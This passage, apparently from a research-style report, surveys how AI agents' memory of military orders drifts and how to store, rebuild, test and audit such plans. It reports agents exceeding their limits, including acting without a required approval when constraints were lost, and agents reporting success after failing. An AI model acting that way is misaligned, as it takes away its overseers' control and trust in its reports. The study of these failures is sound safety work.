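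The wrapper did better than StateMem on the same scenarios, but it needs the full transcript in the context window, which may have room for a brigade's orders but not for ten days of reports. A general summary can't replace the transcript. When Fan and colleagues used a 250-word summary written without knowledge of the question, scores fell below those without any wrapper. An agent that has just compacted its history is working from much the same kind of summary.

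### Retiring the wrong entry

An agent that marks entries as superseded can also retire valid ones. *TASK Memory* (2026) tested automatic marking on two models with about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One version used the model to judge whether a new fact replaced an old one, and it cut Qwen3-8B's stale answers from 53% to 9%. A simpler version relied only on where the system had filed each fact, and it wrongly retired 47% of the facts in a collection about a single subject. Much of a crossing plan concerns a single subject, so matching by topic alone would be a poor way to apply FRAGORDs.

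Models can also delete entries unrelated to the new information. In one method tested in *StaleBench* (2026), a model looks at the five stored facts closest to each new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. Later searches found no version of 13% of facts because the model had deleted them while processing unrelated statements.

Temporary exceptions can also overwrite lasting entries. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports a case in which a system replaced a permanent allergy with a passing cold because it had filed both under the person's state of health. If an agent filed both "reserve" and "on loan" as the status of 3rd Battalion, recording the loan from FRAGORD 2 would erase the battalion's role as reserve, and the record would no longer show which role to restore when the loan ended. The agent should instead suspend the older entry until the exception expires.

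Keeping replaced entries also helps. The system in *Ground Truth First* links each new record to the old one instead of erasing it, and answered 120 of 123 questions about changed facts correctly. When a model in the *PACMI* tests rewrote entries in place, it answered only 42% of questions about the past. *MoM* (2026) proposes storing every replaced value with its source, so that the agent can undo a mistaken replacement. If two messages conflict and neither clearly takes precedence, the system keeps both until a later message resolves the conflict. An agent that received two conflicting crossing times by radio could likewise keep both while it asked the staff.

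### Removing entries without a source

Min and Chen's filter is meant to remove the invented tasks that compaction adds to summaries. After a model writes a summary, the filter splits it into entries and retrieves related passages from the app output. A second model estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those passages or the previous summary. The filter deletes entries below 50% and leaves the others unchanged.

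In one AppWorld task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out. The agent deleted the line and failed in two of three runs. With the filter, the agent set the habit to "no" and succeeded in all three.

Min and Chen tested the filter with two models on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. Compared with compaction alone, adding the filter raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The average success rate rose in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and fell by one point in the other. For GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, compaction had lowered the share solved in all three runs from 78.6% to 64.3%, and the filter brought it back up to 73.2%. The filter cost less than a fifth of a cent per task, and total use of the main model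 fell slightly because the summaries were shorter.

Results depended heavily on which model judged the entries. The best results mostly came from Jev, a separate model that returns a probability instead of text. Using the agent's own model as the judge was better than no filter in one setting but worse in the other three. When given the same requests several times, the agent's model changed its verdict on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

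The filter checks only where an entry came from, so if a report wrongly placed a battery at the quarry, the filter would keep the entry. It also deletes useful entries. In one task it removed a note that a text message should go only to newly registered people, and one of the two agents then failed in two of three runs.

Min and Chen's agents worked from a single instruction that stayed in view, so the filter did not count it as a source. A headquarters would have to count every OPORD, FRAGORD and spoken order as a source. Otherwise, the filter could delete the hospital restriction because it came from an order rather than a tool. Min and Chen did not test a setting with later instructions.

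### Keeping prohibitions outside the summary

A filter that only deletes cannot restore a missing rule. A simple remedy is to keep prohibitions in a separate list that compaction never changes and that the program adds to every prompt. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that finds such constraints in a conversation and stores them apart from the summary.

Keeping an agent's constraints in a compacted history can greatly reduce how often it oversteps them when a limit applies. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested agents on compacted histories with and without their constraints. Agents overstepped their limits in none of the tests with the constraints and in 87% of the tests without them. In one example, the compacted history kept the goal of restoring a service and the means to do it, but left out the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval.

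These figures show what a complete list could achieve in situations that test the limits, not how often an extractor would find every prohibition in an OPORD. A staff officer could enter the most important prohibitions by hand, including those from spoken orders.

If the list held 100 prohibitions of 50 tokens each, it would take up 5,000 tokens, or just over 1% of the 400,000-token window in the earlier illustration. But somebody must remove a prohibition when an order lifts it, and an agent can still break a rule that is in its context. A program that rejects any target inside a no-fire area would protect more reliably than the list alone.

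### Recording uncertainty

An order is in force or it isn't, but a report can be wrong, incomplete or old. BeliefMem therefore stores several possible conclusions about the same thing, each with a score. When new evidence supports a conclusion, its score p becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − e)

where e is the strength of the new evidence and the maximum is 0.99. This formula treats each piece of evidence as independent, so it does not prevent the double counting in the earlier example of smoke over an enemy battery. If the agent scores "destroyed" at 0.8 and then counts two of its own summaries as new evidence of the same strength, the score becomes 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, which the system caps at 0.99.

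Contradictions can cause the opposite error, because even weak evidence for a competing conclusion cuts the old conclusion's score to 0.25. Liao and colleagues also warn that the scores are a model's own estimates, not calibrated probabilities. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a system that, unlike BeliefMem, can lower its confidence over time, but the evaluation never used this mechanism.

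The gains from BeliefMem were modest. On a test of long conversations, it averaged 42.4, compared with 41.0 for the best competing method. On ALFWorld, it succeeded in 58.7% of tasks with its full memory and 59.9% with half of it, compared with 54.0% for the best competing method.

The Progression of States method keeps a fuller record. It lists objects, their states and their relationships, with a source and a confidence for each item. It also lists what the agent still has to find out and do. Before an update takes effect, a separate check looks for contradictions within the record and conflicts with the evidence. If the agent stops making progress, the method identifies how it is stuck and restricts the agent's next actions accordingly.

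The method outperformed every alternative tested on four benchmarks with three models. The gain was smaller where a model already did well. GLM-5.3, for example, solved 93.3% of ALFWorld tasks with its raw history and 97.0% with the method.

The consistency check appears to be essential. The table compares the full method with two alternatives on LOCA-Bench, a test in which the material grows to 256,000 tokens.

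| Model | Raw history | Method without the check | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6% | 44.6% | 56.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9% | 62.7% | 70.9% |

Without the check, a structured record was no better than the unprocessed history. A headquarters might therefore gain little from giving its agent a table of units and routes without a way to find contradictions in it.

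With this method, Qwen3.7-Plus's accuracy at diagnosing faults in software systems rose from 24.3% to 38.8%, but it used five times as many tokens, about 1.8 million per case. A headquarters could probably use that many tokens for a few important decisions, but perhaps not for every spot report.

CUPMEM searches for older entries that a new report may have undermined, both in the report's category and in others that the change might affect. For each entry it finds, a model decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. Marking the value as unknown prevents the agent from using the old value without requiring it to guess a new one.

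The overall rise from 8.7% to 68.0% comes mainly from questions that mention the old belief. CUPMEM did worse on planning requests, passing only 32% after direct changes and 43% after knock-on changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no added memory system, passed 71% and 55% of them. A better base model could therefore help a planning staff more than CUPMEM with a weak one. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* used a different accuracy measure and reports that CUPMEM scored 51.7% on STALE but only 28.1% on another benchmark, where an older memory system scored 43.1%.

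### Rebuilding the plan from the orders

An agent can have a program rebuild its record from the orders in every revision cycle instead of repairing the existing one. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) does something similar for coding agents. It appends each event to a log, and after each addition a program regenerates the summary the agent reads. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) extends the principle to an agent's rules, goals and results, so a user can also reconstruct what the agent believed before a rule changed.

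For the river crossing, the log could look like this:

| Order | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| OPORD | Crossing at 0400 on day 3; 3rd Battalion in reserve; 120 vehicles; fuel = 300 litres × vehicles |
| FRAGORD 1 | Set the crossing to 0600 on day 3 |
| FRAGORD 2 | 3rd Battalion on loan from noon on day 2 to noon on day 3 |
| FRAGORD 3 | Add 30 vehicles |
| FRAGORD 4 | No artillery fire around the hospital until an order lifts this |
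| FRAGORD 5 | Add 24 hours to the crossing time |

At 1300 on day 3, a program that applies these entries in sequence gets a crossing at 0600 on day 4, a battalion in reserve, 45,000 litres and a restriction still in force. It doesn't need a message that the loan has ended. A mistake in the agent's day 2 summary cannot affect the result, because the program never reads that summary.

A program should replay the orders, because even strong models did badly at replay in the warehouse test by Guo and colleagues. Giving the agent a file of old orders to consult is not enough, since access to a saved history did not clearly help coding agents.

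Turning the orders into entries is the difficult part. If FRAGORD 2 had lent the battalion "until six hours after the crossing" but a model entered noon on day 3, every rebuild would repeat the mistake, although correcting that one entry would fix all later plans. Nobody appears to have measured how accurately models translate FRAGORDs into entries. Some parts of an order, such as the commander's intent, cannot be reduced to entries, so a model or an officer would still have to keep that text up to date.

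The log also has to be complete, and the software must not rewrite it. *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026) describes a system that was supposed only to add to its history, but a repair routine could rewrite the whole history without keeping a backup.

### When keeping everything does harm

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether an agent should add to its memory or overwrite it. In *AMBER* (2026), agents that overwrote their notes usually lost an error message within two steps. They repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added notes. In an experiment in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that stored lessons from earlier tasks scored 43.2 when they could rewrite old lessons, 50.0 when they could not, and 70.0 when they could not see the old lessons while writing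 new ones. If the same holds for plans, an agent should rebuild a plan from the orders without looking at the previous version.

Other results favour overwriting. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) provisionally recommends it for facts that people revise, such as schedules. Its agents sometimes found both the old and the new value, then averaged them, asked which was right or chose the old one. An agent that averaged crossing times of 0400 and 0600 would report 0500, a time nobody had ordered.

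Past experience can be worse than none. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents stopped checking how a tool worked once they had used it successfully. After the tool changed without notice, they failed but reported success, and when the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents that had never used the tool. The tasks were short and involved tools rather than orders, but a brigade's agent could make the same mistake by trusting a ford that three convoys had crossed safely before the river rose.

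These findings are easier to reconcile if the log that the agent stores is separate from the plan it reads. The log should keep every order so that nothing is lost, while the agent reads a current plan computed from the log so that it does not see old values alongside new ones.

### Numbered orders, acknowledgements and reissue

Military staffs already use a paper version of this system. They number their FRAGORDs, so a unit that receives numbers 1, 2 and 4 knows that it is missing number 3. If the latest order goes missing, the unit can't tell from the numbers until another one arrives. Units therefore also acknowledge each order, so headquarters can see who has not confirmed receipt. An agent should do both and not present a plan as current while there is a gap in the numbers.

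After many changes, a headquarters can also reissue the whole order with the changes included. Software designers also combine records of individual changes with full copies. *ChronoMem* (2026) logs every change and saves complete snapshots, so the system can restore an earlier state without replaying the whole log.

Lam and colleagues argue mathematically for rebuilding the record regularly. If each update adds at most ε of error, the total after T updates can reach Tε. If the system corrects its record against an unaltered log every N updates, the error stays below about Nε, plus any error the correction leaves behind. The proof assumes that the correction works, and they did not test it in an experiment.

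The earlier example of a 200-item plan shows the possible size of the effect. With hourly updates, an error rate of 0.5% and no repair, 76 items are wrong after four days. If a perfect reissue replaces the plan once a day, the number of wrong items just before each reissue is

200 × (1 − 0.995²⁴) ≈ 23

With a reissue every six hours, it is about 6. The staff would then have to check a complete order four times a day, which may be more than they can manage.

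A restriction can also be lost when a consolidated order omits it. If a FRAGORD does not mention the hospital, the restriction remains in force, but if a consolidated order replaces all earlier orders and does not mention the hospital, units may reasonably conclude that the restriction has ended. Once the commander signs the consolidated order, the agent's mistake is part of the order in force, and comparing the plan with that order will not reveal the mistake. The staff should therefore keep the earlier orders and trace every restriction in them either to the new text or to the order that lifted it.

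## How can drift be measured, before an operation and during one?

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed published test of language models on military planning, stops before there is an order to amend. It gave twenty models the documents a staff would have at the start of a crisis and asked for a mission analysis. Three of the four researchers work at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the U.S. military.

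Each of the ten invented crises comes with ten to twelve documents, including the order from higher headquarters, an intelligence summary and running estimates. Some of their figures conflict by design. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements, and a judge model checked each brief against them without seeing the documents. A brief earns 9 points for meeting a critical requirement and 2 for a minor one, and loses 5 or 9 for a listed mistake, such as presenting an uncertain assessment as fact.

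The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right, and the weakest got 38%. Across the main group of sixteen models, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document answers outright, 49% of those that combine several facts, and 33% of those that need inference. At least 60% of the missed requirements were omissions. Planners wrote no briefs for comparison, so it is unknown whether a staff would have done better.

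The benchmark doesn't measure drift, because it covers one planning step, done once, with every document supplied together and no FRAGORD afterwards. A model's skill at writing a mission analysis could differ from its skill at keeping one up to date over several days. The documents and requirements are public, so researchers could add a chain of FRAGORDs to them.

### A test with several days of orders

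Nobody appears to have published a drift test for military plans. StateMemBench offers a template, and a version for a headquarters could work like this:

1. The testers write an OPORD and a chain of FRAGORDs as a list of events. Each event sets, changes, suspends or cancels an item, and the list records which derived values depend on which items.
2. A program replays the list to find the correct value of every item at every hour. It also computes the superseded values and the answers an agent would reach by skipping an order.
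3. A language model writes the events up as orders and reports. As Fan and colleagues did with their conversations, a program checks that each necessary fact appears in the right place and has the text rewritten if it doesn't.
4. The agent receives the documents one by one over several simulated days, with its usual context window, compaction and files.
5. After each day, the testers ask about every item and score each answer as current, superseded or other.

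The table applies this to the invented river crossing. At 0200 on day 3, the testers ask when the brigade crosses.

| Answer | Score | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0600, day 4 | Current | The agent applied every order |
| 0600, day 3 | Superseded for 1 hour | It missed or ignored FRAGORD 5 |
| 0400, day 3 | Superseded for 30 hours | It used the time in the OPORD |
| 0400, day 4 | Other | It skipped FRAGORD 1 |
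| 0600, day 5 | Other | It applied FRAGORD 5 twice or added wrongly |

Testers should question a copy of the agent and then discard the copy. Questioning the agent itself could prompt it to reread an order and correct its record, reducing the drift being measured. Testers should also have the copy produce documents such as a fire plan, because an agent can recite a restriction and still break it in the plan it writes.

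Some items, such as the hospital restriction, must stay the same throughout, even though the liaison officer's remark about departing patients should tempt the agent to drop that restriction. Such items are a small minority in StateMemBench, but a typical FRAGORD leaves most of a plan unchanged, so a realistic test needs a larger share. Testers should report these items separately, because in a combined score they could hide an agent's failure to update the items that do change.

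The test also has to be long and varied. In the document-editing experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5's score fell from 91.5 after two interactions to 48.3 after twenty, while Kimi K2.5's fell from 91.1 to 64.1. A one-day trial could therefore rate two agents as equal when one would do much worse by day 4. Repeating the same kind of change makes the task too easy. GPT-5.4 finished at about 87 when it repeated a single pair of edits and about 67 when the edits varied.

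### Three measures

The simplest measure is the share of items that are wrong at each check, as in the earlier error counts for the frozen record. Testers could weight the items as MA-Bench does, so that a missing no-fire area counts more than a wrong spare-parts figure.

The second measure is how long ago the value the agent used lapsed. An agent that still gives the time as 0400 on day 3 is using a value that lapsed 30 hours earlier, when FRAGORD 1 arrived. The time since an entry was last updated would be a misleading measure, since the hospital restriction is still right on day 4 although nobody has changed it for more than a day.

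Engineers who study remote sensors make a similar distinction. *Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources* (2026) defines the age of information as the time since the latest available update was generated. The age of *incorrect* information is zero while the estimate is right and grows by one for each time step it stays wrong. For a plan, the second measure is how long an item has been continuously wrong, which can differ from how long ago its value lapsed. Suppose the agent correctly records 0600 after FRAGORD 1 but goes back to 0400 when FRAGORD 5 arrives. At 0200, its entry has been wrong for only an hour, but the 0400 value lapsed 30 hours ago. That difference would suggest that old text is still influencing the agent.

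*The Age of Incorrect Information* (2019), which introduced the measure, lets the penalty rise steadily with time, rise faster and faster, or start only after a set delay. A delay would suit a supply figure that nobody uses until the evening, but for a no-fire area the penalty should start at once.

The third measure is the number of revision cycles an agent takes to correct an error. *Age of Incorrect Information in Random Access Channels without Feedback* (2023) uses a close equivalent, the average time a receiver's estimate stays wrong. In the earlier two-rate model, an agent that repairs 5% of its wrong items per cycle takes 1 / 0.05 = 20 cycles on average to correct one. If the test lasts only 20 cycles, the agent will not correct 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the errors present at the start. Averaging only the corrected errors would make the agent look too quick, so testers have to count each uncorrected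 error as lasting at least until the end of the test.

A wrong item can also become right without any correction, as the frozen record's entry for 3rd Battalion does when the loan ends. The event list reveals this by showing that the correct value changed and the record didn't.

### Auditing a live plan

During an operation there is no prepared list of answers, but the orders are on file. An officer can draw a random sample of entries from the working record and trace each one to the order it cites. The officer also has to check whether a later order changed it. For example, "Crossing at 0600 on day 3, FRAGORD 1" cites its source accurately but may be out of date if a later order changed the time.

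To find omissions, the officer also needs a sample drawn from the orders, because checking citations can miss them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe a document with a paragraph naming seven governments that had offered help or agreed to take in refugees. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited that paragraph three times but referred only to "willing regional partners". Anyone who checked the citations would have approved the brief, but a staff could not have told from it which embassies to call.

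Small samples can easily miss errors. If 10 of a plan's 200 entries are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 34% chance of containing none of them. The sample must include 51 entries to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Sampling is much better at detecting a badly damaged plan. If 60 entries are wrong, 20 checks will almost certainly find some. Sampling is a poor way to find a single missing prohibition, so the staff should check every prohibition each day and sample the rest.

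A staff can test its auditors by planting errors in a copy of the plan that no unit will use. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers. Three of the stronger AI reviewers caught 57 to 73% of the subtlest errors. Two others, built on open-weight models, caught fewer than 3% of all the errors. If an auditor finds 14 of 20 planted errors (70%) and 7 real ones, the plan probably contained about 7 / 0.7 = 10 real errors, of which about three remain. This estimate holds only if the real errors are about as easy to spot as the planted ones.

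The staff can also compare the whole working record with a fresh rebuild. Lam and colleagues propose periodically correcting an agent's memory against an unaltered log, and the same comparison can measure drift. Once a day, a program or a second agent rebuilds the plan from the original orders without seeing the current version. Software lists every item on which the two versions differ, and an officer looks up the order for each. The number of items on which the working record is wrong directly measures its drift from the orders.

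Errors that both versions share don't appear on the list. For example, one model may misread an order the same way both times. A model from another company might be less likely to repeat the mistake. Orders given by voice are missing from both versions until someone writes them down.

Asking a model to review the record in a new session takes fewer resources but finds less. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reviews in a new session caught 48% of factual errors and 13% of contextual ones. Reviews in the session that produced the work caught 50% and 18%, so using a new session had no clear benefit.

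Sampling and rebuilding don't show whether the record matches the situation on the ground. In a computer-simulated exercise, the simulation can supply the true position of every unit. In an operation, a program can test the record against each new report by saving the unit's entry before the agent reads the report, then comparing the two. This will underestimate drift, because units that have lost contact send no reports, and their entries are the most likely to be out of date.

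### Why similarity scores miss a changed hour

Software can also compare two versions of a plan by their overall similarity, which needs no list of items. Lam and colleagues define semantic drift this way:

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

M is the agent's memory and K is a correct reference, in practice the unaltered log. E is an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists treated as directions in space. If the directions are the same, the similarity is 1 and the drift is 0.

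Two texts can be a small distance apart even when their meanings are opposite. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares versions of a long sentence saying that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gives 0.98. By the formula, the harmless rewording counts as twice as much drift as the negation. A fire plan that permits fire near the hospital could likewise score as almost identical to one that forbids it.

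Embedding models are particularly weak at handling numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, they did no better than guessing. Military times have four digits, and grid references usually have six or more. The questions were about finance and left out comparisons of dates and times, so the result is only indirect evidence of how the models would handle military orders.

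*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of 24 embedding models, the similarity between numbers followed how they are written more closely than their size. In a six-digit grid reference, the first three digits give the distance east in units of 100 metres. Changing 451873 to 551873 alters one digit and moves the target ten kilometres, while changing 499873 to 500873 alters three digits and moves it 100 metres. A measure based on how numbers are written would rank the 100-metre move as the larger change.

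Laban and colleagues tested general similarity measures on 9,851 edited documents, using their own field-by-field scores as the standard. None came close to replacing those scores. The best measure, GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, had a rank correlation of 0.634 with them, or about 40% of the variance. Many of the documents were easy to judge, because one that has lost half its text is obviously damaged. Where the length had changed by no more than a fifth, the correlation fell to 0.474, or about 22%. Embeddings and model judges tended to overrate damaged documents. A plan with one wrong time in it keeps its length, so it belongs with the harder cases.

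A program that compares both versions of the plan item by item avoids the problem. It reports any difference in the crossing time, however similar the surrounding text is.

### How far judges agree

Some parts of a plan, such as the commander's intent, have no single value that a program can compare, so a person or a model has to judge them. Raw agreement between judges can look better than it is, because two judges who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

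κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement between two judges and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Fan and colleagues had models from two companies decide which of 36 wrong answers were drift, the models agreed on 69.4%. Since each labelled more than half of the answers as drift, they would have agreed on 51.5% by chance, so κ = (0.694 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) ≈ 0.37. Two passes by one model reached a κ of 0.67. A staff that used only one model as a judge could easily mistake its consistency for accuracy.

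Military experts don't agree much more. Four trained planners each graded the same 190 items for MA-Bench, and their agreement was 0.42 on a related scale for groups of graders. They split evenly on 26 items. The judge model matched the majority on 78% of the remaining items, which makes it about as reliable as another planner. Agreement was weakest on the most serious mistakes, partly because those items were confusingly worded.

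Drift is better measured without a judge where possible. Fan and colleagues let models answer in free text, and a simple text-matching program could grade only 28% of the answers, although it agreed with the judge on 94.1% of those. A headquarters could require times, grid references and quantities in a fixed format, which would let a program grade nearly all answers.

### What a reader can catch

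Officers will still read what the agent writes, and reading does catch errors. The review *For the record*, which covers studies on software that drafts medical notes, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. This is worrying because omissions were the most common failure in MA-Bench. No comparable study of staff officers appears to exist.

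Longer products contain more of what a staff needs but take longer to check. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed their 3,000-word limit, GPT-6 Astra's briefs grew from about 2,300 words to 7,100, and its weighted score rose from 0.485 to about 0.56. At 250 words a minute, the reading time rose from 9 minutes to 28. If the agent reissued even a 3,000-word plan every hour, an officer would need almost five hours a day to read it, plus time to check it against orders.

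An officer can save time by reading only the changes since the last version. This shows altered text, and deleted text if the software marks deletions, but not entries that should have changed and didn't. To find such entries, the officer needs a list, drawn up from each new order, of the items that order could affect. After FRAGORD 3, the list would include the fuel requirement, and the officer would see that the figure in the plan was still 36,000 litres.
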